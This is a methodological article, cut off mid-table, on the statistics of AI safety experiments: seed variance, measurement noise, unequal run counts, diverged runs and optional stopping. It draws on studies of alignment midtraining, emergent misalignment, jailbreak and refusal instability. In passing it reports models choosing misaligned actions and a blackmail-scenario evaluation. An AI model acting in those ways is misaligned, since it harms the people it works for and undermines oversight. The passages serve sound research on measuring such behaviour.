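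The evidence for the six-point harm from documents about misbehaving AI is much weaker. The harm disappeared on a second set of questions, where the model trained on those documents and the model trained on ordinary data both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time. After further training, the model trained on those documents was the less misaligned of the two.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak and colleagues tried a similar intervention on a larger model. They made three runs from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Two of the runs included *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and the final training. One used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, and the other used 230,000 about misaligned AI. The third run skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in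 reasoning, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the predicted order. This is modest evidence on its own, because three runs would fall into that order one time in six if the documents had no effect. On agentic tasks, the average scores were "not significantly different". But each condition had only one run, so that comparison could only account for variation in the testing. Chance differences between the runs could have cancelled a real effect of a few points. An effect as large as the 36 points in the smaller models would have been hard to miss.

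On one benchmark, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about failures may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid them. Ordinary variation between runs is a simpler explanation, and this design can't exclude it. The same three runs are better evidence that scores on every chat evaluation except a blackmail scenario improved during reinforcement learning, because all three runs went through it instead of just one.

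*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment with 3,202 test items. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight models once on each of thirteen datasets, using a single seed, and drew ten answers to each free-form prompt. Twelve of the datasets have a control version with the same prompts but harmless answers. Each control run used the same seed as its harmful counterpart, so according to the paper, a difference between the two cannot come from training randomness.

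Using the same seed for two runs does not necessarily remove seed noise from their difference. The runs start with the same weights and see the examples in the same order, but different training answers then change the weights in different ways. A starting point that works well for one dataset may work badly for the other. If the run deviations each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between paired runs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is zero only if the correlation is perfect. A single pair is not enough to estimate ρ.

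A small difference in any one combination of model and dataset is therefore weak evidence. A pattern across the whole grid is much stronger evidence, because eight models and twelve datasets with controls make 96 pairs of runs. Twenty years after the original paper, Hurlbert pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments allow valid tests. A grid like this one does if the claim is about the average effect across models and datasets, because the researcher can check whether the effect recurs across models. The controls also showed almost no emergent misalignment, so training noise can't have been producing large increases, at least in models trained on harmless answers.

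The "runs" in a results table are not always training runs. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit that compares a model before and after an intervention. One language model proposes differences between the two versions, and another tests each proposal on fresh answers. The results are averages over three runs, each of which repeats the audit on the same two models without retraining or re-editing them.

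Pope and colleagues also analysed how well the proposed differences told the two models apart. The choice of intervention explained 36.6% of the variance and the run only 0.02%. The audit is therefore highly repeatable, but applying the same intervention again could still have different side effects. In one case study, they rewrote ten facts in a Llama model, including one whose answer they changed to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model's unrelated answers drifted towards Albania and the Soviet Union. Rewriting ten other facts would probably have caused a different drift. Repeated audits are a reasonable check on a claim about this edited model, but a claim about the editing method needs evidence from several edited models.

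### An F ratio far below 1

Pooling measurements can also make F much too small, as happened in a study by Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They damaged an image-describing model by adding noise to its weights, to try to reproduce the naming errors of 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Each of 50 seeds determined which parts of a layer the noise affected. For each seed and patient, they counted how many of seven response categories the damaged model could match.

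Yang and colleagues ran a one-way analysis of variance to check whether the seed mattered, with the 50 seeds as groups and the 278 patients as observations in each. F was 0.285 on 49 and 13,850 degrees of freedom, with p above 0.999, which they interpret as excellent stability.

If the observations are independent and the seed has no effect, F should be close to 1. In Fisher's soil experiment, a ratio of about a half was unremarkable because there were only four groups. With 50 groups, 95% of ratios would lie between about 0.64 and 1.43, so a ratio of 0.285 is far too low to be due to chance. The observations in different groups must be related, and here the same 278 patients appear under every seed.

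Some patients' errors are easier to match than others'. These differences increase the spread within each seed's group, which inflates the denominator of F. They add nothing to the numerator, because every group contains the same patients and so their differences affect every group's average equally. If patient differences make up a share r of the variance within groups and the seed has no effect, F will be about 1 − r. An F of 0.285 would therefore fit a share of about 70%. With the denominator this inflated, the test could easily miss a real effect of the seed.

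The overall match rate is stable across seeds, but the F test was a poor way to show it. A summary by seed is more convincing. On average, the model closely matched 252.8 of the 278 patients, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 between seeds.

Safety benchmarks have the same structure when every run answers the same prompts. Grouping the answers by run puts all the differences between easy and hard prompts into the denominator of the F ratio. A researcher who wants to keep the individual answers can first subtract each prompt's average across runs and correct the degrees of freedom to match. For comparing interventions, it is simpler to analyse one score per run.

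### Seed variance and measurement noise

The within-group mean square of 8.0 in the worked example includes both seed variance (real differences between trained models) and measurement noise. The F test needs no correction for this, since both affect the intervention means and are in the error term. But a team needs to separate the two to decide whether to spend additional money on training or on testing.

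Suppose a team trains n runs of an intervention and puts each model through the whole benchmark m times, with fresh answers each time. Let σ²_run be the seed variance and σ²_measurement the variance of one model's score between tests. Averaging a model's m scores leaves measurement noise of σ²_measurement/m, and averaging over n independent runs divides everything by n:

variance of the intervention's mean score = σ²_run/n + σ²_measurement/(nm)

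More runs reduce both terms, but more tests reduce only the measurement term. Collecting more answers therefore can't bring the variance below σ²_run/n, which is the entire seed variance when there is only one run.

A team can estimate σ²_run and σ²_measurement separately by testing each model m times, where m is at least 2. The variance between one model's repeated scores estimates σ²_measurement. Subtracting σ²_measurement/m from the within-group mean square of the averaged scores gives an estimate of σ²_run. If the result is negative, teams usually report zero.

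The ten models in the example took the test only once, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit for the noise from sampled answers. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For a model that scores 30% on 500 prompts, the variance of the score is at most 0.3 × 0.7/500 = 0.00042, or 4.2 square points. The average over the ten runs is about 4.1. Answer sampling therefore explains at most about 4.1 of the 8.0 square points, which leaves at least 3.9 for seed variance. (With seven degrees of freedom, the 8.0 is itself a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from 3.5 to 33.)

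The limit of 4.1 assumes that a model is equally uncertain about every prompt. Real models always refuse some requests and always fulfil others, so only the prompts whose outcome varies add noise. A model that always fulfils the same 30% of prompts and refuses the rest has no answer noise.

*The Instability of Safety*, by Erik Larsen, gives an idea of how many prompts lie in between. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four finished models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers.

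Across the five seeds, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. The judge caused some of these changes. For one model, it was solely responsible for at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero. The changes were also concentrated in certain topics. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a benchmark with many of them will have noisier scores.

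These changes matter a great deal for any single prompt but largely average out in a total score. Suppose each model's result is a coin toss on a quarter of the 500 prompts in the worked example and always the same on the rest. The variance from sampling answers would then be 125 × 0.25/500², or 1.25 square points. This is less than a third of the upper limit and would leave 6.75 of the 8.0 for seed variance.

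The nested formula shows what extra testing would achieve in each case. The table gives the standard error of the control's mean:

| Design for the control | If answer noise is 4.1 of the 8.0 | If answer noise is 1.25 of the 8.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 runs, tested once | 1.26 points | 1.26 points |
| 5 runs, tested ten times | 0.93 points | 1.17 points |
| 10 runs, tested once | 0.89 points | 0.89 points |

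Even with the most answer noise possible, doubling the number of runs helps slightly more than testing each model ten times. With the more realistic amount of noise, testing ten times helps very little. It may still be worthwhile, because testing usually takes much less compute than training.

In some experiments, measurement noise is as large as the differences between runs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) retested fixed models on competition mathematics with three sampling seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. Three independent training runs of the paper's method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Most of that spread may have come from measurement noise rather than from differences between the trained models.

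### What a shared prompt set cancels

The choice of prompts is another source of noise. The 500 prompts are a sample of the harmful requests the team could have used, and a different 500 might be easier to refuse.

Much of this noise disappears from a comparison if every run is tested on the same prompts. Suppose the benchmark contains unusually tempting requests, which add two points to every score. The means become 34, 29 and 25 and the grand mean becomes 30.7, but the differences between scores stay the same, and so do both mean squares. If each run had its own random set of prompts, the prompts' effect on the score would vary from run to run and become part of the within-group mean square.

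The usual error bar on a benchmark score can be too wide or too narrow for comparing two training recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used 1,000 test items, which implies a margin of about ±3.4 points for the choice of items. Much of that margin cancels when two recipes are tested on the same items. But it also leaves out the variation between training runs, which was roughly twice as large. Asking the same model the same questions again would have added no information, because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer.

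Giving every run the same prompts does not cancel differences in how runs respond to particular prompts. One run may be weak against role-play and another against requests disguised as programming tasks, so the mix of prompts will favour one of them. Adding more prompts can average this out, but collecting more answers to the same prompts can't.

An earlier study, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024), shows how large this effect can be in image classifiers. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. A trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so there was no answer noise. After the longest training, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures was 0.149 percentage points. Jordan then split the test pictures in half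 and found that the network that did best on one half did no better than average on the other. Most of the seeds that scored unusually well did so only on those particular pictures.

To estimate the real differences in quality, Jordan calculated how much the scores would vary if each network's errors on different pictures were unrelated, and subtracted this from the observed variance. For n test pictures,

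true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of test scores − (1/n²) × Σᵢ variance of errors on picture i]

where each variance is taken across runs. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. The same calculation works for a safety benchmark, with prompts in place of pictures, if the team has enough runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* makes a related correction for answer noise, because with 20 answers per prompt even two identical models would not seem to fail on exactly the same prompts.

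Despite Jordan's result, much of the seed noise in safety scores could be real. Networks trained for only four epochs had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points, compared with an observed 0.56. True differences between runs were also substantial when the test pictures came from a different source than the training pictures, and when Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT. Safety work often resembles these cases because it involves short fine-tuning and test prompts unlike the training data.

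Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured all of these components in a single experiment with tiny networks that learn to find a red ball in a simulated grid of rooms within 32 steps. One type of network, an LSTM, carries memory from step to step, and the other has no memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained each type with the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in all, tested every final network on the same 64 maps, and then repeated the test three times. The maps correspond to prompts, and the random choice of moves during a test corresponds to sampled answers.

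For s runs, q maps and r tests, the variance of a network type's mean score is

σ²_seed/s + σ²_seed×map/(sq) + σ²_noise/(sqr) + σ²_map/q

The seed×map term is for runs that do unusually well or badly on particular maps. The final term is for the difficulty of the maps and applies only to claims about new maps. In a comparison on shared maps it cancels. For one run of the network without memory, tested once on 64 maps, the published estimates work out as follows:

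| Component | Square points | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 32 | more runs |
| Seed × map | 3 | more runs or maps |
| Evaluation noise | 21 | more runs, maps or tests |
| Map difficulty (new maps only) | 14 | more maps |

Evaluation noise made up 37% of the variance between runs on the shared maps. It made up 16% for the network with memory and 25% for the gap between the two types of network. Most of the variation came from real differences between runs, so extra tests would have helped only a little.

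The experiment also lets us check whether matching seeds removes training noise. The success rates had standard deviations between runs of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the other type. If sharing a seed made no difference, the gaps within pairs would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or about 12 points. The published confidence interval for the average gap implies almost exactly this value. Matching had no visible benefit here, although it might do more in EMERGE, where the paired runs start from the same model.

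The result was very different for a yes-or-no measure. Reveron-Fonseca counted a network as having "acquired" the task if its success rate was at least 75% in two consecutive tests during training. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs acquired the task. But replaying the saved networks with new random moves changed the verdict for 8 of the 30, and evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in verdicts. Detecting a ten-point gap between the network types would take about ten seeds using the final success rate and about a hundred using the verdict. Testing each network three times would roughly halve the number of seeds needed for the verdict but barely change the number needed for the success rate.

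A threshold causes this problem because a tiny change in a score near the threshold reverses the verdict. Safety teams face the same risk if they label each run as passing or failing. With a pass mark of 30% in the worked example, the control's first run and A's second would both score exactly 30%. A single changed answer could decide whether either run passed, even though it would move that run's score by only 0.2 points.

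## Unequal numbers of runs

In the worked example, the control has five runs, A has three and B has two. Such an *unbalanced design* is common in model training, where some interventions cost more than others and some runs fail. With a single factor, unequal counts do little harm in themselves beyond making some comparisons less precise, but the reason for them can do much more. A team that drops its failed runs, or keeps adding runs until it likes the result, can report a difference where none exists.

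### What imbalance leaves intact

With unequal numbers of runs, the between-group and within-group sums of squares still add up to the total, and the F test needs no correction. If the runs' results are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the true means are equal, F follows the F distribution exactly, with k − 1 and N − k degrees of freedom. The Johns Hopkins notes prove this without assuming equal group sizes.

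The factor nᵢ in the between-group sum makes this possible. The mean of nᵢ runs has variance σ²/nᵢ, so B's mean tends to fall further from its true value by chance than the control's does. Multiplying each squared distance by nᵢ puts the distances on the same scale. The p-value of 0.016 therefore needs no adjustment for the 5–3–2 split, although an unbalanced F test can give a very inaccurate p-value if the variance across seeds also differs between interventions.

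Users of statistical software often have to choose between Type I, Type II and Type III sums of squares, but the choice makes no difference when there is only one factor. Each type measures how much the sum of squared errors falls when a factor is added to the model, and the types differ only in which other terms the model already contains. By the definitions in ETH Zurich's *Factorials Part II*, a single factor is added to a model that contains only the grand mean, so all three types give 128.1.

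Type I, II and III sums of squares can disagree when a team varies a second factor, such as the base model, because unequal counts make the factors overlap. If most runs of A use the larger base model, A and model size can both account for the same variation. Smith and Cribbie explain in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data* (2014) that Type I assigns the shared variation to whichever factor comes first, while Types II and III assign it to neither and differ in whether they also adjust for an interaction between the factors. In an invented study of diet and exercise in Online Statistics Education's *Unequal n*, the sum of squares for diet is 1,210 under Type I, with diet first, and 391 under Type III.

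People sometimes blame imbalance for a problem that has another cause. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Cross-Architecture Refusal Fragility Under Batch Perturbation* (2026) tested whether processing prompts in batches changes the refusals of finished models. The lab first had four models from one kind of alignment training and one from each of three other kinds, and the kind of training seemed to matter (p = 0.008). The lab then added eight models, so that each kind had three or four, and p rose to 0.131, or 0.942 when the lab counted models instead of prompts. The new data, rather than the better balance, may have caused the rise. The first p-value also treated prompts as the repetitions, and with only one model of a kind, the effect of the training can't be separated from the effect of the model.

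### Precision depends mostly on the smaller group

The difference between two intervention means has variance

σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The smaller group contributes the larger fraction. With σ² at 8, as in the worked example, ten runs give a noticeably better comparison when the team splits them evenly:

| Runs of one intervention | Runs of the other | 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
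| 5 | 5 | 0.400 | 1.79 points |
| 8 | 2 | 0.625 | 2.24 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 2.31 points |
| 10 | 3 | 0.433 | 1.86 points |
| 30 | 3 | 0.367 | 1.71 points |
| unlimited | 3 | 0.333 | 1.63 points |

Splitting ten runs 8–2 gives the same precision as 3.2 runs of each, so the imbalance wastes more than a third of the training.

The last four rows are relevant to teams whose control takes much less compute to run than their intervention. If the intervention has three runs, the sum stays above 1/3 however many control runs are added, because the intervention's own mean remains uncertain. Going from 10 to 30 control runs lowers the standard error from 1.86 to 1.71 points. Adding a fourth intervention run instead, with the control still at 10, would lower it to 1.67. Extra control runs also improve the estimate of σ² by adding degrees of freedom.

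The overall F test is also less sensitive to an intervention with few runs. Suppose an experiment splits ten runs among three interventions, and two of them have the same true mean while the third's is six points lower. If the third has n₁ of the N runs, the difference adds 6² × n₁(N − n₁)/N to the expected between-group sum of squares. That is 90 if it has five runs but 57.6 if it has two, so the test is more likely to miss the same six-point difference with two runs.

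### Two grand means

The control has the most runs, so it pulls the grand mean up to 28.7, compared with 27.3 for the plain average of the three intervention means. With 50 control runs and the same control mean of 32, the grand mean would be 31.4, even though the interventions would be unchanged.

The F test requires the weighted grand mean, but that mean is a poor reference point for describing results. A is 1.7 points better than the weighted grand mean but only 0.3 points better than the unweighted one. A reader who saw only the first figure might think A was clearly better than average, when most of that advantage comes from the number of control runs. The five-point difference between A and the control doesn't depend on which grand mean is used, and it is closer to what a safety team wants to know.

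### The variance between interventions

Researchers sometimes want a single number for how much interventions differ, apart from the noise. If the true means μᵢ are independent draws from a population with mean M and variance τ², that number is τ², the *between-intervention variance component*. The between-group mean square is unsuitable because its expected value includes σ² and increases with the number of runs.

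For fixed true means, the expected between-group mean square was σ² + Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²/(k − 1), where μ is the weighted average of the true means. The sum in it can be rewritten with distances from M:

Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² = Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − M)² − N(μ − M)²

Each (μᵢ − M)² averages τ², so the first term on the right averages Nτ². The distance μ − M equals Σᵢ nᵢ(μᵢ − M)/N, which has variance τ²Σᵢnᵢ²/N². Multiplying by N gives τ²Σᵢnᵢ²/N for the second term. After division by k − 1,

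expected between-group mean square = σ² + n₀τ²

n₀ = (N − Σᵢnᵢ²/N)/(k − 1)

The effective group size, n₀, equals n when every intervention has n runs. When the counts differ, n₀ is below the average group size, and it falls further below as the counts become more uneven. In the worked example, Σᵢnᵢ² is 25 + 9 + 4 = 38, so n₀ is (10 − 3.8)/2 = 3.1, compared with an average of 3.3. With counts of 8, 1 and 1, n₀ would be 1.7.

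Replacing the expected values by the observed mean squares gives an estimate of the component:

τ² ≈ (64.05 − 8)/3.1 ≈ 18.1

Its square root is about 4.3 points, a standard deviation between the interventions' true means.

This estimate is meaningful only if the interventions represent a larger population. If a team picked twenty fine-tuning datasets at random from a repository and trained several runs on each, τ² would describe how much safety varies across all the datasets in that repository, including the untested ones. Here the control and the two safety methods were chosen deliberately, so the 18.1 describes only the spread of these three means, and a team that wants to know whether A works can ignore it.

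Even with random groups, three are far too few to estimate the variance component. If we treat the noise variance as known, a rough 95% interval for the component in the worked example would run from 3 to 800. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that write to their own memory store, shows how misleading an estimate from so few groups can be. The groups were seeds, with five runs of the agent for each. The estimated share of variance due to differences between seeds was 2.0% with three seeds, 68.8% with nine and 67.6% with 53. At a share of 68.8%, five runs with one seed carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.688) = 1.33 independent runs, so the first fifteen runs were equivalent to about four independent runs.

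If the interventions really were a random sample, the best estimate of the population mean M would come from the Johns Hopkins formula, not from either of the two grand means. The formula weights each intervention in proportion to 1/(τ² + σ²/nᵢ). In the worked example it gives 27.5, close to the unweighted mean of 27.3. Most of the uncertainty would come from which interventions were in the sample, so extra runs of the control would do little to reduce it.

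### Negative estimates

This variance estimate is the difference between two noisy numbers, so it can be negative even though a true variance can't. It is negative whenever F is below 1, which would happen 59% of the time if the three interventions in the worked example had identical true means. Fisher's soil experiment would also have given a negative estimate.

Minitab's *Assessing sources of variation with variance components* lists four responses to a negative estimate: use zero, keep the negative number, suspect the statistical model, or collect more data. Using zero is usually sensible for a single study. But the raw estimate is correct on average only because its negative values balance the ones that are too high, so anyone averaging estimates over many studies should keep the negative ones. According to SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates*, ordinary noise or outliers can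 produce a negative value even when the true component is positive. A strongly negative value is a reason to suspect the statistical model. Yang and colleagues' F of 0.285 would have given such a value, because the same patients appeared in every group.

Other methods rule out negative values from the start. Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, used a restricted form of maximum likelihood, which finds the permitted values that make the observed data most probable. Unequal group sizes are another reason to consider such methods. *An overview of variance component estimation* (1995) reports that the estimate from mean squares is then still unbiased but has no other optimal property, and that likelihood methods were already replacing it.

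### Runs that diverge

Unequal run counts don't bias a comparison if the cause is unrelated to the scores. A team may decide in advance that it has enough compute for five control runs but only two of B, or a power cut may destroy two runs of A. In both cases the runs it has are still a fair sample, and the team loses only precision.

The situation is different when the intervention itself makes the group sizes unequal. Online Statistics Education describes an invented experiment on public-speaking anxiety in which four of ten people leave the treatment group because they don't want to describe an embarrassing moment in public, while nobody leaves the control group. The six who stay were probably less anxious to begin with, and no statistical adjustment can repair the comparison.

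In model training, the runs that drop out are usually those that *diverge*, meaning that training becomes unstable and the model's errors grow instead of shrinking. Suppose the team trained A five times, not three, and left out two runs that diverged, whose models fulfilled 45% and 49% of the harmful requests. Including them raises A's mean from 27% to 35%, so A goes from five points better than the control to three points worse. The F ratio falls from 8.01 to 1.71, and p rises to 0.24.

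Adding the scores back is not always right either. A badly diverged model may produce only gibberish, which fulfils no harmful request and so scores 0%, the best possible result. Two such runs would lower A's mean to 16.2 and make the method look better because it broke the model. If the diverged models can't be tested at all, their scores could be anything from 0 to 100, which puts the mean of the five runs between 16.2 and 56.2. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) discusses several ways to fill in such gaps, from the average of the surviving results to the worst possible value. For A, the first gives 27 and the last 56.2, so whether A beats the control would depend on the rule chosen.

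Many researchers don't report this choice. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reviewed 482 studies that tested statistical methods on artificial data. Only 23% mentioned missing results, and 14% described how they were handled. The consequences can be large. A well-known rule in medical statistics requires ten cases of the outcome for every variable in a study's model. The simulation study that advocated this rule has over 8,000 citations, but later research found that its results depended on how it handled runs that failed to converge.

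The most common remedy in that review was to drop only the failed result and keep the other methods' results. Pawel and colleagues point out that this favours a method that fails on the hardest datasets, because the other methods are still evaluated on them. Dropping the whole repetition for every method makes the comparison fairer when all methods analyse the same dataset. It is less useful for training runs that share only a seed, because a seed that gives a bad run for A needn't give one for the control. Dropping the control's matching runs would then mostly discard good data.

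Training replacements until A has five successful runs still gives a mean that describes only the runs that converged. That can be reasonable to measure, since a developer who sees a run diverge would normally retrain before releasing anything. But then the rule for discarding a run must use only what the developer would notice, such as the training error, and the failure rate is part of the result. If two runs in five diverge, each usable model takes 1.67 runs on average.

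Krishnamachari recommends writing the exclusion rule before running anything, never excluding a run because of the outcome under study, and reporting how many runs were lost. If the exclusions materially change the main result, the paper should show that result with and without them. For A, that means reporting the mean of 27, the scores of 45 and 49, and the fact that two of the five runs diverged.

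Excluding runs because of their safety scores would bias the result even if no run had diverged. If a team keeps the best three of five ordinary runs, the mean of those three will be about 0.55 standard deviations better than the true mean, or 1.6 points in the worked example. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls doing this deliberately "seed hacking" and simulates it with data from 500 training runs of an image classifier. Choosing seeds at random would produce about 50 false improvements in 1,000 comparisons at the 0.05 threshold. With hand-picked seeds, a test based on standard deviations gave far more false improvements than a paired t-test.

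### Adding seeds until the result looks clear

A team can also bias its results without discarding anything, by letting the scores decide when to stop training. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*.

Suppose B's true mean is 25, and a pair of runs averages either 23 or 27 with equal probability. The team trains one pair. If the average is 23, it is pleased and stops. If the average is 27, it suspects bad luck and trains another pair, which either brings the overall mean down to 25 or leaves it at 27. Over many such experiments, the average reported mean is

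½ × 23 + ¼ × 25 + ¼ × 27 = 24.5

This is half a point too low, even though the team included every run it trained. It also creates an imbalance that can be a warning sign, because the experiments that end with two runs are exactly the ones that got 23. In the worked example, B has two runs and a mean of 23, but a reader can't tell from the scores whether the team planned two runs or stopped there because it liked the result.

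Optional stopping also distorts p-values. A team that tests after one batch of runs, and tests again after a second batch of the same size if the first result wasn't significant, has two chances of a false positive. If the size of the noise is known, its false-positive rate at the 0.05 threshold is about 8% instead of 5%. With five tests it is about 14%, and with ten about 19%. Ten unrelated experiments would give at least one false positive 40% of the time, but the rate is lower for repeated tests because they share most of their data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) made this problem widely known as one of several kinds of undisclosed flexibility that greatly raise false-positive rates.

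*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disagrees with this account, arguing that the final test, taken by itself, still has its stated error rate, and that stopping at any significant result, in either direction, does not bias a conclusion about direction. Both points are correct in a narrow sense. But a team that works this way will announce a difference that isn't there more than 5% of the time, and a reader deciding whether to trust a safety method needs to know that rate. Teams also rarely treat the two directions alike, since few would stop and publish as soon as their own method looked significantly worse than the control.

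The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Penn State Psychology's *Questionable research practices* passes on a recommendation that authors choose their stopping rule before collecting data and report it, even if the rule is arbitrary. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) similarly froze its thresholds and main measures before the final experiments, ruled out extra seeds, and kept every seed regardless of its result. It reports that several of its hypotheses failed.

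A team that has already looked at its results can start again with fresh seeds. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the first fifteen runs, on three seeds, split eight to seven between two extreme outcomes. The researchers wrote down how they would judge a repeat, then ran the agent 220 times on 44 unused seeds. These runs split 39 to 173, with eight in between, so the earlier even split was an accident of which three seeds were used. The seeds for a repeat must be new. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) notes that rerunning an entire simulation at a larger size with the same starting seed reproduces the old data and adds to it, so the bias remains.

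When runs are expensive, a team may have good reason to stop early if the answer is already clear. It can do so without inflating the false-positive rate if it decides in advance when to test and sets a stricter threshold for each test. With two planned tests, a threshold of 0.025 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%.

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) developed a more efficient version for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The researcher sets a maximum number of runs, trains each method in batches of, say, five, and tests after every batch. The test compares the observed gap with the gaps that appear after randomly reassigning the scores to the methods, so it doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve. Its thresholds account for the repeated testing and the number of methods. In one simulated walking task,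 five runs each were enough to separate two well-known algorithms, SAC and PPO. In another, the test detected no difference between them even after the maximum of 30 runs each.

For small numbers of runs, Mathieu and colleagues' proof that AdaStop controls false positives applies only when the methods' score distributions are identical. If two safety methods have the same average score but one varies more between seeds, the test may declare a difference more often than its stated error rate allows.

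## Interventions that change the spread between runs

A safety intervention can make training less predictable while improving the average score. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared five image generators trained on data that was 1.21% unsafe with five trained on data with no unsafe material. Removing the unsafe material lowered the average share of generated images that were unsafe from about 22% to about 18%, but it raised the standard deviation of that share from 0.65 to 2.68 percentage points. Training seeds accounted for 6% of the variance with the unsafe material and 55% without it, mainly because two of the five seeds gave safer models than the rest.

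The lower average for the filtered data looks real, although the published margin of error is too narrow. The researchers tested each of the five models with five generation seeds, and the width of their 95% interval, 16.7% to 18.8%, matches a calculation that treats all 25 measurements as independent. Treating only the five models as independent widens the interval to roughly 15% to 20.5%, still below the 21.5% where the interval for the unfiltered data starts.

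Ordinary analysis of variance is poorly suited to interventions that change the spread between runs, because it uses a single noise estimate, the within-group mean square, for every intervention.

### Why pooling fails

The within-group mean square weights each intervention's variance by its degrees of freedom, so the intervention with the most runs has the most influence on it. But the uncertainty of a comparison usually comes mostly from the intervention with the fewest runs, since the difference between two means has variance

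σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

Suppose a team has eight runs of a steady intervention, with variance 4, and two runs of an erratic one, with variance 16. The pooled variance is (7 × 4 + 1 × 16)/8 = 5.5, so the standard formula estimates the variance of the difference between the two means as 5.5 × (1/8 + 1/2), or about 3.4. The true variance is 4/8 + 16/2 = 8.5. If the erratic intervention has the eight runs instead, the formula overestimates the variance, giving about 9.1 when the true value is 4.

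The last column of this table shows how often the standard test then finds a difference at the 0.05 threshold when the true means are equal and the scores follow a bell curve:

| Runs of the steady intervention | Runs of the erratic one | Variance of the difference by pooling | True variance | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6% |
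| 2 | 8 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 1% |

The test in the bottom row gives false positives only 1% of the time, but for the same reason it will also miss many real effects. In the middle row, the pooled figure is right on average, and the false positive rate is only slightly off. Box (1954) showed in *Some Theorems on Quadratic Forms* that moderately unequal variances do little harm to the F test when the groups are equal in size, but much more when they are not.

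The F test can produce too many false positives when the spread between runs differs greatly across interventions. Suppose four interventions have three runs each, and three of them score almost the same every time while the fourth varies widely. If all four true means are equal, the F test will find a significant difference about 18% of the time. Nearly all the noise comes from the fourth intervention's three runs, which supply two degrees of freedom, but the test's threshold is based on eight.

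### Three stable interventions and an unstable one

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports data very close to that extreme case. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to answer Korean prompts in a different style, and measured a behaviour that the training did not target. The test used 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social bias. Each question describes a situation involving social groups and asks something the description doesn't answer, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown. The original model picked a specific answer 18.59% of the time. A run's score is the change in that percentage after fine-tuning, so a positive score means more unjustified answers.

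Han kept the training recipe the same and varied the form of the answers that the model learned to imitate:

- *Neutral* used answers that Qwen3.8-27B itself had written before any of this training, which were long and often hedged.
- *Length-matched* used the same answers, cut off after a sentence or two.
- *Style* used short rewritten answers.
- *Hedge-preserving* used short answers that kept the hedges and clarifying questions.

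Han added the hedge-preserving version because shortening the answers had also removed many of their hedges. Without that version, Han could not have separated the effect of brevity from the effect of sounding certain. The three runs of each version differed in the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights.

| Intervention | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
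| Neutral | −1.388 | −1.597 | −1.597 | −1.53 | 0.015 |
| Length-matched | −0.577 | −0.012 | −0.872 | −0.49 | 0.191 |
| Style | +1.339 | +0.455 | +0.651 | +0.82 | 0.216 |
| Hedge-preserving | −0.639 | +1.708 | −2.519 | −0.48 | 4.485 |

The first three interventions don't overlap at all. The runs of the fourth cover more ground than the other nine runs put together. Han does not report an analysis of variance, but the scores are enough to calculate one, first without the unstable intervention and then with it:

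| Interventions | Between-group sum of squares | Within-group sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | F | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three stable ones | 8.26 | 0.84 | 2 and 6 | 29.4 | 0.0008 |
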